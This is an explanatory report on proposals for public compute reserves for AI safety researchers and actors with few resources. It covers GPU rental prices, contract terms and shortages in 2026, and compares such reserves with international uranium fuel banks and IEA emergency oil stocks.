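# Public compute reserves for AI safety research and for actors with few resources

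## What a compute reserve is and why people propose one

A compute reserve is computing capacity that a public body or a trustee sets aside, under fixed rules, to guarantee access for named groups of users. Compute means processing power, and the compute used to train, run and study AI systems comes mostly from graphics processing units (GPUs), which are specialised chips housed in data centres. The proposed reserves would serve two groups. The first is people who do AI safety research, which aims to reduce or measure the risk that AI systems cause harm. The second is actors with few resources, such as universities, nonprofits, small firms and poorer countries. The idea is modelled on the stocks of oil and reactor fuel that governments and international bodies keep in case normal supply fails.

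The difficulty of getting compute is easiest to see among small buyers. In 2025 a start-up backed by Y Combinator, a Californian investor in very young companies, needed 120 GPUs for a two-month training run and could not find a suitable contract, according to Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*, a reprinted Wall Street Journal report of October 2026. *How GPU Access Helps Startups Be Agile* (Midha and Harris, 2024) describes a start-up that, in 2023 or 2024, had signed for a set number of GPUs when its supplier announced a three-month delay because a bigger customer had offered three times the price. Midha and Harris write for the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, which had invested in the start-up. TechRadar's *The UK's AI strategy is missing one crucial piece*, an opinion piece from autumn 2026, retells the story without giving its date.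 It describes a typical customer as a British company that has raised a few million pounds and needs 500 GPUs for eight weeks.

Suppliers usually price compute by the GPU-hour, which is one AI chip used for one hour. Running 500 GPUs day and night for eight weeks uses 672,000 GPU-hours. At $2.35 an hour, the going rate in March 2026 for a one-year contract on Nvidia's widely used H100 chip, that would cost about $1.6 million. Plenty of start-ups and some research groups could raise that much, but few suppliers will sell an eight-week contract at all, let alone at the one-year rate.

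### Three ways to obtain chips

A buyer can own chips, reserve them for years, or rent them briefly. Owning suits a company such as Meta, which runs its own data centres and can keep the chips in use. A long reservation is a contract for a fixed number of chips over one to five years, often on "take-or-pay" terms, which means the customer pays even for chips it doesn't use. Short-term rental lasts less than about three months and includes on-demand chips rented by the hour, "spot" chips that the supplier may take back at short notice, and brief contracts.

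A team with one experiment to run wants to rent chips for a short time, and suppliers serve that part of the market last. *The Great GPU Shortage*, published by the data and consulting firm SemiAnalysis in April 2026, describes short-term capacity as, in many cases, whatever is left over. AI labs, meanwhile, sign contracts for four or five years and take 50 or 100 megawatts at a time, or roughly 24,000 to 48,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips.

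Lenders' requirements explain much of this. Most of the chips for rent belong either to the giant cloud companies (Amazon, Microsoft, Google) or to "neoclouds", younger firms that borrow money to buy GPUs and lease them out. *Nvidia GPU Debt Backstop Unleashes the AI Project Trinity* (Nishball, Cheang and Fong, 2026), another SemiAnalysis report, explains that lenders will finance a neocloud's chips only when one of the giants, with its investment-grade credit rating, has promised to pay for them, most often for five years. A neocloud that rented briefly to many small customers would have to borrow without that promise, which in the report's model raises its cost of funds from 5.62% to 10% and cuts its pre-tax margin from 14.8% to 5.4%. One large customer also takes less effort to sell to than dozens of small ones and leaves no idle weeks between tenants, so large customers are favored without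 anyone judging whose work matters more.

### Prices, contract terms and queues in 2026

The price of renting an H100 fell steadily for more than two years before rising again. One-year contracts went from $2.70 to $3.40 an hour in the first half of 2023 down to $1.45 to $1.95 in October 2025, according to a price history on the page for SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*.

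| H100, dollars per GPU-hour | Composite index | On-demand | One-year contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 2.84 | 2.20–3.00 | 1.45–1.95 |
| January 2026 | 2.82 | 2.20–3.00 | 1.50–2.05 |
| February 2026 | 2.83 | sold out | 1.80–2.35 |
| March 2026 | 2.80 | sold out | 2.00–2.70 |
| April 2026 | no figure | sold out | 2.10–2.70 |

In March, the composite index, which blends prices from across the rental market, hardly moved, so it didn't show that on-demand chips had run out altogether. SemiAnalysis explains that on-demand suppliers keep their prices fixed for long stretches, so when demand surges, they run out of chips before they raise prices.

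Contract prices kept climbing, and by October 2026 the one-year H100 rate was 60% higher than a year earlier, according to SemiAnalysis figures that Hindustan Times reports. Rents for newer chips rose faster, but two press accounts of the same data, from the price tracker Ornn by way of Andreessen Horowitz, disagree on how much. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports increases since January of 160% for the H200, 120% for the B200 and 35% for the H100. The Russian technology site iXBT's *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026) gives 143%, 111% and 54% for the same chips, and adds that H100 and B200 rents first fell about 23% below their January level before recovering from April. That early dip does not fit the SemiAnalysis contract survey, which shows H100 prices rising throughout the first quarter. In all of these series, rents ended October well above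 where they began the year. The latest dollar figures, $2.95 an hour for an H100 and $9.52 for a B200 on 28 November, come from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026), a weaker source that names no index.

Several claims about this market come from people with something to sell. The TechRadar piece is by an employee of io.net, which sells access to pooled GPUs, and it recommends public money for pooling GPUs. Its statement that rents for Nvidia's latest chips rose by nearly half in two months matches figures from Tunguz (2026), a venture investor, who wrote in April that the hourly rent of a Blackwell chip (the generation that includes the B200) had gone from $2.75 to $4.08. Tunguz also reports that CoreWeave, one of the largest neoclouds, raised prices by 20% and its minimum contract from one year to three. The TechRadar piece also says that companies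 use only 5% of the GPU capacity they pay for, and that British start-ups asked a government fund for 67 million GPU-hours in three months. It names no source for either number, so both are weak evidence. SemiAnalysis has an interest too, since it sells price data and helps buyers find chips, but its table clearly shows both the long slump and the shortage.

Contract terms are a bigger obstacle for a small team than the hourly price. Hindustan Times reports that suppliers now often want as much as 30% of a multi-year contract upfront, and sometimes a guarantor. Nishball and colleagues knew of only a few neoclouds that still offered one-year rentals in July 2026, and some of those demanded full payment in advance. A three-year minimum would commit the team that needs 500 GPUs for eight weeks to 13.1 million GPU-hours, nearly twenty times what its project requires. At $2.35 an hour, that is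 about $31 million. A 30% deposit alone would be about $9 million, almost six times the cost of the GPU-hours the project needs.

Buyers also face long waits. When SemiAnalysis staff looked for 64 H100s or H200s in early 2026, half the suppliers they asked had sold out, and customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online until August or September. In October, Kawale and Srivastav (2026) reported in *Artificial intelligence's next big bottleneck in India is a very small chip* that Indian founders and investors described waits of three to four months. Even the payments company Juspay, which has the money to buy, had commitments from suppliers for delivery three to six months out.

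### What sets a reserve apart

Governments already help people get compute, mostly through programmes that are not reserves. *Computing Commons* (Davies and Vipra, 2025) uses "public compute" for any initiative that spends government funds to give particular groups access to computing, whether through state-owned supercomputers or vouchers for commercial clouds. A voucher or other subsidy lowers what the user pays, but the user still waits in the same queue. Davies and Vipra also warn that this support may simply subsidise the incumbent cloud companies.

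Building more data centres increases the supply of compute but does not determine who gets it. *Data Insights*, published by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that new global AI computing capacity doubles every nine months. Rental prices still rose in 2026 because the largest buyers had contracted for much of the new capacity before it was built.

A reserve adds a promise of availability. Somebody has to define which chips, or claims on chips, belong to it, who may use them, and in what order. This matches the first of the design principles that Elinor Ostrom drew from long-lived fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems, which is to define clearly both the resource and the people entitled to use it. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, applies her principles to AI and stresses her distinction between a governed commons and open access, where anyone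 may take and nobody is guaranteed a share. Compute needs such limits because a GPU-hour that one team uses is unavailable to every other team. Ostrom's principles also give users a say in changing the rules, which a reserve managed by a trustee might or might not do.

Some people use "reserve" more loosely. Nagar and Eaves (2025), in *Building Public Compute for the Age of AI*, call CalCompute, California's planned public computing cluster, a "public AI compute reserve", although a shared cluster without guaranteed access would not be a reserve in the stricter sense. The word can also mean computing capacity that a government keeps for national emergencies and defence. The state would use that capacity itself to keep functioning in a crisis, and a safety researcher or a small university would have no claim on it. The two kinds of reserve could share a building, and in an emergency they would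 compete for the same chips.

Full compute reserves modelled on a nuclear fuel bank are still proposals. A fuel bank stores low-enriched uranium for states whose normal supply of reactor fuel fails. Various public computing programmes already have some of the features of a full compute reserve.

### The case for a reserve, and the cash-grant objection

People argue for reserves on two grounds, and the grounds support different things.

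One argument for a reserve comes from the economics of public goods. A public good is something that nobody can be excluded from using and that one person can use without leaving less for others. Nagar and Eaves point out that those who produce such goods capture little of their value and so depend on outside support, and that compute is now one of the inputs they must pay for. They are writing about universities and nonprofits like Wikimedia, but the same reasoning applies to safety research. Suppose a team finds a reliable way to tell whether an AI model is concealing a dangerous ability, and publishes it. Every developer and regulator can use the method and the public is safer, but the team earns almost nothing from it. A funder that considers only its own return will pay for less of this work than society would want. AI companies do fund some safety research, because failures in their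 products drive customers away, so the argument predicts too little research rather than none. Even at a rich company, work with distant benefits can lose out to other projects. Hindustan Times reports, citing unnamed sources, that Demis Hassabis, who ran Google's AI lab DeepMind until August 2026, was frustrated at how little compute went to long-term research.

This is a good argument for public funding, but it doesn't by itself justify a reserve, because a government could give grants instead.

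The other reason for proposing a reserve is that small buyers can be shut out of the market. When supply is tight, suppliers choose customers by the size and length of the order and by credit rating, and a small buyer can fall short on all three however good its work is. Nishball and colleagues observe that small buyers want GPUs and can pay for them, but have no credit rating to show the lenders who finance the chips.

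Both arguments for a reserve face the objection that funders could give people cash instead. A grant lets a research team choose its own chips and supplier, or spend the money on another researcher if that would do more good. The funder does not have to run a data centre, predict which chips people will want in three years, or keep hardware idle for users who may not come. To answer this objection, advocates of a reserve have to show that people lack access to compute, and not only the money to buy it.

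There is decent evidence that in 2026 money alone is not always enough to get compute. The Indian start-ups often had free cloud credits on top of their funding and still had to wait. "The challenge with AI compute is not just affordability, but access", one investor told Kawale and Srivastav. Perhaps stronger evidence is that Y Combinator set up a cluster for its start-ups in July 2026, when it could have given them more money instead. Andreessen Horowitz already had a similar programme, Oxygen, which supplies GPUs to companies the firm invests in. These are in effect small private reserves. They also help investors win deals, so they are not purely evidence of need, but a firm would be unlikely to go to the trouble of leasing chips if cash worked as well. Most safety researchers and universities have no such sponsor.

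Some of the evidence weakens the case for a reserve over cash grants. Buyers who offer enough money can get GPUs sooner. The customer who offered triple got the start-up's GPUs, and SemiAnalysis found buyers in the spring competing to pay $14 an hour for spot B200s on Amazon's cloud. A big enough grant could even cover a three-year contract, with the team subletting the months it did not need, as some renters already do. But a funder that signed the long contract itself and gave many teams short turns would have built most of a reserve. The access problem is also not permanent. Before late 2025, neoclouds competed hard on price to fill their chips, and in a market like that a cash grant works well while a reserve looks like expensive insurance. Finally, nearly all of this testimony comes from start-ups and those who invest in them or sell to them. It is a reasonable guess, but only a guess,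 that an independent safety group would meet the same terms.

The shortage of short contracts may also ease without public action. Nvidia has begun to guarantee neoclouds a minimum income on their chips for about six years, in return for a share of revenue above that minimum. One stated aim is to offer ordinary customers rentals of less than a year. In an illustration by Nishball and colleagues, a GB300 rents for $6.75 an hour at first on terms of a year or less, against about $4.00 on a fixed six-year contract. If such rentals became plentiful, small buyers could get chips at a steep premium, and a grant that covered the premium would be enough.

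## How international fuel reserves work

Three stocks of uranium back up the commercial market for reactor fuel. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes civilian nuclear power and inspects it for signs of weapons work, owns one in Kazakhstan. Russia keeps another at Angarsk in Siberia, and the United States keeps a third in South Carolina. They are the closest existing model for a compute reserve, since each holds a defined amount of uranium and has written rules about who may apply and when.

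The countries that pay for international fuel reserves hope to make new uranium enrichment plants look unnecessary. Natural uranium contains less than 1% uranium-235, the kind that splits easily in a reactor, and most power reactors need between 2% and 5%. Enrichment plants raise the share. In a history of the IAEA bank, Rauf (2015) counts only five commercial sources of enrichment (China, France, Russia, the United States and the European company Urenco), but their capacity exceeded world demand, and a buyer with money could normally get fuel. Some governments still worried that a supplier's government would block a sale for political reasons. A country can protect itself against that by building its own enrichment plant, but Harvey explains in *From Theory to Reality* that such a plant needs only fairly small changes to make uranium for bombs.

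### The IAEA bank in Kazakhstan

The IAEA bank began with a private offer in 2006, when the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit, promised $50 million from the investor Warren Buffett on condition that the IAEA raise another $100 million. The United States gave $49 million, the European Union up to $25 million, Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates $10 million each and Norway $5 million, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA approves 'fuel bank' agreements*. With Buffett's money, the total is about $150 million. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan's *بنك الوقود النووي في كازخستان* puts the European share higher, at about $32 million, and says the donations are enough to run the bank for twenty years.

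The IAEA's 35-member Board of Governors approved the bank on 3 December 2010, but no uranium arrived for nearly nine years. Talks with Kazakhstan alone took almost three and a half years, which Rauf blames on inexperience on both sides and on the IAEA's demands. He also complains that the IAEA's staff gave the Board no detailed financial plan and that the donors never insisted on one, even though tens of millions of dollars of taxpayers' money were at stake. The IAEA received the first 32 cylinders on 17 October 2019 and the last 28 on 10 December, which brought the stock to 90 tonnes.

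Operators refuel a power reactor in batches, called reloads, that each replace part of the core. By Rauf's estimate, the bank's 90 tonnes amount to about three reloads, while the market supplies more than 380 a year. A stock that small is unlikely to distort the market, which the IAEA has promised to avoid. It could keep one country's reactor running through a political dispute, but it could not supply a whole region. Reactor designs need different levels of enrichment, and Rauf sketches a mix of three levels that would give each design then on the market at least one reload.

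The IAEA owns the uranium, but Kazakhstan rents it a building at the Ulba Metallurgical Plant for one euro a year and is responsible for safety and security there. The plant's technicians need the IAEA's permission to enter the building, except in an emergency. Kazakhstan has no coast, and the railway to the nearest port, St. Petersburg, runs several thousand kilometres, mostly through Russia. The IAEA therefore signed a transit agreement with Russia in 2015 and, according to Al Bayan, another with China in 2017.

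A reserve's owner may also be bound by its suppliers' conditions. Governments that supply uranium often keep a right to approve later transfers of it, a condition known in the trade as a "flag". If the IAEA had bought uranium on such terms, a supplier could have vetoed a delivery from a reserve meant to protect buyers from suppliers. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, announced in 2009 that it would buy only uranium free of conditions that defeated the bank's purpose. Some supplier states still wanted a say, and the IAEA's staff resisted. The Board's model contract for recipients nevertheless contains a clause that lets the IAEA honour its obligations to the country the uranium came from. How far that clause could delay a delivery is unclear, as it has not been tested. Anyone who holds donated chips or cloud contracts in trust, meaning under a legal duty to use them for stated purposes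 and users, would also have to settle with the donors whether they keep any right to approve who receives them.

### One request from start to finish

Suppose a country with a single power reactor learns that its supplier's government has stopped the next shipment of uranium. The country must first try to replace it by asking other companies and friendly governments. It may turn to the IAEA only if they can't or won't sell. This last-resort rule limits a reserve to applicants who have failed to get fuel on the ordinary market.

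The IAEA also requires that the disruption come from "exceptional circumstances" affecting the availability or transfer of the uranium. A country would not qualify merely because it thought the price was too high. On a natural reading, it also would not qualify if it lost its place in the queue to a richer customer, as small buyers of compute often do. Copying this wording into the rules of a compute reserve would therefore exclude most of the people the reserve is meant to help.

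The applicant country must also have a comprehensive safeguards agreement, a treaty that puts all its nuclear material under IAEA inspection. The IAEA must have concluded in its latest yearly inspection report that the country has not diverted any of the material it declared. The Board must not be looking into any safeguards problem in that country.

The IAEA's Director General decides whether a country's request meets the criteria and keeps the Board informed. The Board wrote the criteria in advance, so its members don't have to argue about whether they like the country.

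If the request is approved, the country signs a supply agreement and pays the full cost of restocking the bank before any fuel is shipped. If the crisis has doubled the price of uranium, the country would presumably pay the doubled price. The bank insures countries against being unable to find fuel to buy, but it doesn't help those that can't afford it. A compute reserve on the same terms would not help a team without money.

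Once the IAEA has been paid, the Ulba plant prepares the cylinders and ships them by train. Under the arrangement Rauf describes, the country takes ownership at the plant and bears the risks of transport. The cylinders contain uranium hexafluoride, which is not yet reactor fuel. Another factory must turn it into powder, press the powder into pellets and build them into assemblies for the country's particular reactor. If the dispute that stopped the country's uranium supply has also cut it off from that factory, the bank cannot help. Harvey mentions this gap when he suggests extending supply guarantees to fuel fabrication.

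The contract then allows the country to use the uranium only for power-reactor fuel. Under the model contract, the country may use it only at the plant whose supply failed, unless the IAEA agrees to another location. The contract bans using the uranium for weapons research or any other military purpose. The country needs the IAEA's consent to enrich the uranium further, reprocess it or pass it to anyone else, and the inspections continue for as long as the material exists.

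### Angarsk and the American reserve

Russia moved much faster than the IAEA. The Board approved the Angarsk reserve on 27 November 2009, Russia and the IAEA signed the agreement in March 2010, and the reserve opened fully stocked on 1 December 2010. It must have helped that one government already had the site, the uranium and the budget. Russia pays for storage, security and inspections as well as for the 120 tonnes of uranium, which the IAEA valued at about $250 million, according to World Nuclear News' *Go-ahead for nuclear fuel reserve* (2010).

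Russia owns the uranium, but Harvey writes in *The Low-Enriched Uranium Fuel Reserve at Angarsk* that the Director General decides who gets it. Russia must hand over the amount he asks for, and the IAEA passes it to the recipient. Rauf adds that Russia consented to such transfers in advance, which avoids the dispute over flags. The buyer pays the current market price, and Nuclear Engineering International reports that the proceeds go towards refilling the reserve. If prices rise between the sale and the refill, Russia pays the difference, whereas the IAEA bank's charge is designed to make the buyer cover the whole cost of restocking.

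The Russian reserve is vulnerable because the uranium is stored inside Russia. If the Russian government broke its agreement, it would damage its reputation, but the IAEA would have almost no way to retrieve the uranium. The IAEA is in a better position in Kazakhstan because it owns the uranium there, but that arrangement took thirteen years of fundraising and negotiation.

The American Assured Fuel Supply started out as weapons material. In 2005 Energy Secretary Samuel Bodman set aside 17.4 tonnes of surplus highly enriched uranium for dilution. In a 2011 Federal Register notice setting out the rules, the Department of Energy said it expected this to yield about 290 tonnes of low-enriched uranium. About 230 tonnes would form the reserve, enough for roughly six reloads of an average 1,000-megawatt reactor, and the rest would pay for the processing. The department first planned the reserve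 for foreign countries with good nonproliferation records. Congress then asked it to let American power companies buy as well.

Foreign buyers have to go through an American supplier. According to a Federal Register (2013) notice, the supplier writes to the Department of Energy with facts showing that the uranium is unavailable in the time the reactor needs it, and with details of the reactor, licences and transport. The department estimates that the form takes eight hours on average to complete. A committee of its officials makes a recommendation, the Secretary of Energy decides, and the State Department must agree before any uranium goes abroad. For some sales, the department must also assess the effect on the American uranium industry.

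This reserve offers little reassurance to a country that fears the US government will cut it off, because US officials decide on every request. It protects much better against a broken plant or an unreliable supplier elsewhere.

| | IAEA bank | Angarsk | American Assured Fuel Supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock | 90 tonnes | 120 tonnes | About 230 tonnes |
| Funding | Donations of about $150 million | Russia | US government, with part of the diluted uranium covering processing costs |
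| Who decides | IAEA Director General | IAEA Director General | US Secretary of Energy; State Department must agree to foreign sales |
| Who is eligible | IAEA member states with a comprehensive safeguards agreement, no finding of diversion and no open safeguards issue | IAEA member states without nuclear weapons that meet similar safeguards conditions | American companies, buying for users at home or for foreign users with good nonproliferation records |
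| Price | Full cost of restocking | Market price of the day | Price based on market indices at delivery |
| Replenishment | Buyer's payment restocks the bank | Proceeds go towards refilling | No refill rule in the 2011 notice; proceeds go to the US Treasury |

Tonnes are a safer basis for comparison than reloads, because reactors differ in size and in the enrichment they need, and the sources evidently refer to different reactors. The American figure implies about 38 tonnes per reload and Rauf's about 30. World Nuclear News equates Angarsk's 120 tonnes with six reloads or one full core, while Harvey equates them with two full cores.

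Governments have also tried to guarantee fuel without storing any. Britain proposed an "enrichment bond" in 2007, and the Board approved it in March 2011. Under the bond, a supplier's government promises in advance to license exports to a country if the IAEA confirms that the country meets the safeguards conditions. The supplier's ordinary contract then goes ahead. Harvey points out that no court could punish a government for breaking this promise. But the government would have to break it openly, after the IAEA had cleared the buyer, and everyone would see the refusal as political. Japan suggested in 2006 that suppliers sign standby agreements with the IAEA, which would match their spare capacity to a country in need. Harvey calls this a virtual reserve. The Board had not adopted it when he wrote.

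### Assured supply in return for restraint

The uranium reserves are meant to assure countries of fuel so that they have less reason to build enrichment plants. Former senator Sam Nunn, co-chairman of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, feared that if dozens of countries interested in nuclear energy also began enriching uranium, the risk of proliferation would go "beyond the tipping point".

Recipient countries do not promise to refrain from enrichment in return for access to the fuel. The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty recognises an "inalienable right" to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and the IAEA Board affirmed when setting up both IAEA-approved stocks that they do not affect this right. A country may already have an enrichment programme when it applies, or start one the year after. The donors are betting that most governments would rather not spend the money on enrichment.

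Many developing countries suspected that rich countries would begin by offering fuel and end by demanding that everyone else give up the right to enrich uranium. In 2009 and 2010 the Non-Aligned Movement, a bloc of more than 100 mostly African, Asian and South American states, rejected attempts to discourage peaceful nuclear activities on the ground that they were "sensitive". Harvey, who is sympathetic to the reserves, concedes that these countries were right about the sponsors' motives: the sponsors do want fewer enrichment plants, and they chose inducements because they could not get a ban.

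The objection changed the rules. Members of the movement held 14 of the Board's 35 seats, and sceptical governors limited the entry conditions to the safeguards agreement that the treaty already requires. Britain had wanted countries in its bond scheme to accept the Additional Protocol, an optional agreement with the IAEA that adds to the basic safeguards, but the Board approved a version without this condition. Harvey argues that supporters of nonproliferation lost little, because more countries may decide against enrichment if more of them can rely on the reserves. On this argument, it would make no sense to turn countries away for refusing extra inspections.

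Harvey calls the terms very basic, while Rauf thinks they are stricter than any national export controls. They may be looking at different parts of the deal. To qualify, a country must agree to little more than most countries already have, but once it accepts the uranium, it needs permission to do almost anything with it except burn it in the reactor. Goldschmidt (2009), in *Assurance of Nuclear Fuel Supply*, argued that qualifying was too easy, because a country could meet the IAEA's draft conditions while inspectors still had unanswered questions about material it had never declared. The Board later added a requirement for a comprehensive safeguards agreement, but not for the Additional Protocol, which Goldschmidt preferred.

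The other objection from Goldschmidt, a former head of the IAEA's safeguards department, is harder to answer. The draft rules covered only disruptions unrelated to technical or commercial considerations, so the Director General would have had to judge why a supply had failed. The supplier might claim that the buyer broke the contract, while the buyer claims that the supplier's government stopped the shipment. The IAEA would not have seen the contract. Disputes under such contracts normally go to three arbitrators, who may take months or years, and a reactor operator cannot wait that long. Goldschmidt also doubted that the Director General could confirm, as the rules required, that the country could not buy substitute uranium anywhere.

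The IAEA's present criteria partly solve this problem, since "exceptional circumstances" is a looser test and does not require anyone to say who broke the contract. Someone must still show that no other supply is available. American officials require the applicant to supply the evidence, which is sensible but favours applicants with good lawyers. This might come up once a decade with uranium, but the managers of a compute reserve with a last-resort rule would have to decide every week whether a small team had tried hard enough to rent GPUs elsewhere.

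In 2010 John Ritch, who headed the World Nuclear Association, a trade body for the nuclear industry, questioned whether anyone would ever use such a reserve. World Nuclear News, which the association publishes, quotes him as saying that nobody had explained how a law-abiding country might be refused fuel by other governments and then turn to "the same governments" for it through the IAEA. His question is a good one, though the association's members sell fuel and might be expected to favor the existing market.

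The best answer came later that year, when the Board approved a stock that the IAEA would own. If no supplier country has attached conditions to that uranium, none can veto its release. A law-abiding country that had fallen out with its main supplier could then apply if other suppliers were too slow or too nervous to step in. The stock would be useful only in these narrow circumstances. If all the big suppliers were determined to deny a country fuel, the Director General would be very unlikely to send it any, because those governments sit on his Board and the uranium would have to cross Russia or China by train.

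The best-known fuel cutoff came after the Iranian revolution of 1979, when the United States stopped supplying fuel for a research reactor in Tehran. Iranians still cite this as a reason not to trust foreign supply. The IAEA bank would not have covered this case, because it serves only power reactors. According to Harvey, by 2010 Iran's safeguards violations would have disqualified it from the Angarsk reserve as well.

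### The record of use

No country appears to have drawn on the IAEA bank. The Ulba plant stated that nobody had requested any uranium since the bank began operating in December 2019, according to The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel*. In the same article, a plant spokeswoman gave the stock as 90 tonnes, which matches the IAEA's own description. In January 2026, the Kazakh newspaper correspondent Вологодская (2026) reported in *Безопасность, не вызывающая сомнений* that all 60 cylinders were in place. Specialists had tested 24 of them for leaks in 2023 and the other 36 in 2024. The bank could in principle have been used and refilled, but the plant's statement makes that unlikely.

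The record for the other two reserves is less certain. The American notices date from 2011 and 2013 and don't mention a sale. Harvey wrote about Angarsk in 2010 and 2011, when the reserve had barely opened. In 2015, Rauf described all of the reserves as backups and reported no withdrawals. There could have been a withdrawal since then.

Like fire insurance, the IAEA bank can be worth having although nobody has used it. It may even prevent the emergencies it exists for, because a government gains less from cutting off a neighbour's fuel if the neighbour can get a reload from Kazakhstan.

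However, the bank would also be idle if the market had worked well and nobody had needed help. That seems the likelier explanation, since more than 380 reloads a year were on sale and there was capacity to spare in 2015. Harvey foresaw in 2010 that few or no countries might join the Angarsk scheme for this reason. Evidence that the reserves had restrained anyone would be a government that had planned an enrichment plant and dropped it because its fuel supply was now secure. Neither Harvey nor Rauf names one, though both wrote before the IAEA bank opened. Harvey also warned that the reserves would not constrain a country that wants enrichment for prestige or to keep open the option of a bomb. Iran fits this warning. By 2026, according to Al Bayan, it had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, far beyond the level a power reactor needs.

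The bank has shown that an international body can raise money from several governments, buy a scarce and dangerous material, store it in another country and keep it intact for years. Diplomats took enough notice that in 2026 they discussed Kazakhstan as a possible custodian for Iran's stockpile, as RFE/RL's *Iran's Uranium Stockpile May Put Kazakhstan At The Center* reports. Holding that stockpile would be a different job, and Al Bayan's experts caution that the bank has neither the legal basis nor the equipment to hold highly enriched uranium.

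The process for releasing fuel, which would matter most to users, is untested. The bank has never supplied uranium to a country in trouble, and the Director General has never had to rule on a disputed request, so nobody can say how many weeks a release would take. The bank's history is even weaker evidence about a compute reserve, whose managers would receive requests from the first day and have to choose among them. Uranium also keeps for many years in its cylinder, so little is lost by leaving it unused.

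### Oil stocks

Governments have repeatedly used their emergency oil stocks. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an organisation of 32 countries, was created in 1974, the year after the first oil crisis. Its founding treaty requires each member to hold oil equal to at least 90 days of its net imports and, in a major disruption, to release stocks and restrain demand (IEA, 2013). Net exporters have no minimum, according to the IEA. Members may count commercial stocks as well as emergency stocks, and some governments require oil companies to hold part of the total.

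When the oil supply fails, the IEA's member governments meet, agree on a total to release, and each puts its share on the market. Buyers don't have to apply to the IEA or prove that they are in trouble or have tried elsewhere, which avoids Goldschmidt's problem, but they aren't guaranteed any oil. A poor country outside the IEA benefits only if the extra oil lowers the world price or eases the shortage. The equivalent for compute would be a government renting out its GPU-hours to anyone whenever the market was tight, in the hope that some would reach safety researchers.

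The members have acted together six times: in 1991, 2005 and 2011, twice in 2022, and in March 2026, when war in the Middle East had all but stopped traffic through the Strait of Hormuz. On 11 March, the day after an emergency meeting of member governments, the IEA announced that its members had agreed unanimously to release 400 million barrels. Bloomberg's *IEA to release record 400 million barrels of oil from stockpiles* (2026) reports that members held more than 1.2 billion barrels in public stocks at the time, and that companies held another 600 million under government obligation. The release was more than a fifth of that total.

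The members assigned the barrels within four days. The IEA (2026) breakdown shows two ways of running a reserve. Countries in the Americas offered 172 million barrels from government stocks and none from stocks that companies are required to hold. European countries offered 75 million barrels from company stocks and only 33 million from government stocks. A state can evidently build a large reserve without owning most of it, if it can require companies to hold the stock and release it when ordered.

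Delivery took far longer than the decision. Boursorama's *Les libérations de pétrole provenant des stocks d'urgence de l'AIE devraient s'accélérer* reports that members had released 349 million barrels by 13 November, eight months later. Another 71 million were due by the end of February 2027, at about twice the pace of September and October, which the IEA expected to bring the total to about 420 million.

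By then the shortage of crude was ending. On the day it gave those figures, the IEA forecast that supply would exceed demand by 1.7 million barrels a day in the fourth quarter, according to Reuters' *World oil market is returning to surplus as Gulf exports recover*. There was still a case for releasing the remaining barrels, since diesel was still scarce and 15 million of them were diesel. The Trump administration also wanted cheaper fuel before the midterm elections, and in October it pressed the other members of the G7 group of rich countries to release more, according to Al Bayan's *من يعيد ملء احتياطيات النفط؟*. Analysts at JPMorgan thought the resulting deal mostly brought forward oil that governments had already promised.

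Energy ministers can act on a crisis that no rule foresaw, but they can also keep selling when an election is near. An IAEA Director General who applies fixed criteria to a single applicant has much less room for such discretion. IEA members still had around 1.1 billion barrels of public stocks in early October, according to Xinhua's *IEA members support accelerating release of about 100 mln barrels of oil* (2026). The American reserve, the largest of them, had fallen to 282.7 million barrels by mid-October, its lowest level since 1982.

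## What a compute reserve can hold when computing time cannot be stored

Computing time cannot be stored the way oil or uranium can. If a GPU sits idle for a day, those 24 GPU-hours are lost, and running the chip harder the next day won't recover them. A compute reserve therefore has to be a claim on hours that chips will produce later, when somebody needs them, rather than a stock of GPU-hours.

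A trustee could store the chips themselves in a warehouse, but no one could compute with them until the trustee had a building with power, cooling and network equipment. Once it had paid for all that, it would have little reason to leave the chips switched off.

### Where the comparison with uranium holds

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) compares compute with uranium in some detail, though its main subject is how governments can oversee AI. It argues that compute is easier to govern than data or algorithms because it has four properties. Compute is detectable, since large AI projects need thousands of chips in data centres that draw a lot of power. It is excludable, because whoever controls the hardware can keep other people from using it. It is also quantifiable, and its supply is concentrated, with a few companies dominating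 the design of AI chips, their manufacture and the machines used to make them.

Uranium shares these properties, and most of them help a reserve. A trustee can limit access to approved users, and an auditor can check that the promised capacity exists. Because supply is concentrated, a government that wanted cloud companies to set capacity aside would need to deal with only a few firms, but a reserve that wants to buy chips also has few sellers to choose from. Sastry and colleagues note that between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the goods on the control list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries, while some steps in making chips depend on a single company.

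The comparison works less well for chips. Sastry and colleagues point out that a chip does the processing, and data is the material it processes. That makes a chip more like a centrifuge, a spinning machine that enriches uranium, and a data centre more like an enrichment plant. On this view, a compute reserve resembles a guaranteed turn at an enrichment plant. Japan's suggestion that suppliers keep spare capacity on standby is closer to this than the cylinders in Kazakhstan are, but it was only a suggestion, so there is no experience to learn from.

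Sastry and colleagues give other differences between compute and uranium. Customs officers have more trouble finding chips because chips are not radioactive, but this matters for export controls and hardly at all for a reserve. Low-enriched uranium has few uses, whereas a powerful AI model has many. Model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, would trouble a trustee most, because anyone who has a copy can run the model with far less compute than the training took. The IAEA keeps its controls on uranium for as long as the material exists, but a compute trustee could only stop a user's next job and could not recall a model that the user had already published.

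### How fast chips lose value

Accountants commonly assume that a GPU lasts six years and loses a sixth of its purchase price each year. Andreessen Horowitz found that 2026 rents for every model it tracked were 9% to 143% above the level this schedule implies, Asianet Newsable reports, and even the six-year-old A100 cost more to rent than it had in January. But these figures come from an investor in AI companies and cover a year of shortage. In the preceding slump, rents on one-year H100 contracts fell by more than 40% in about two and a half years. Budgeting a reserve on 2026 prices would therefore be a large gamble.

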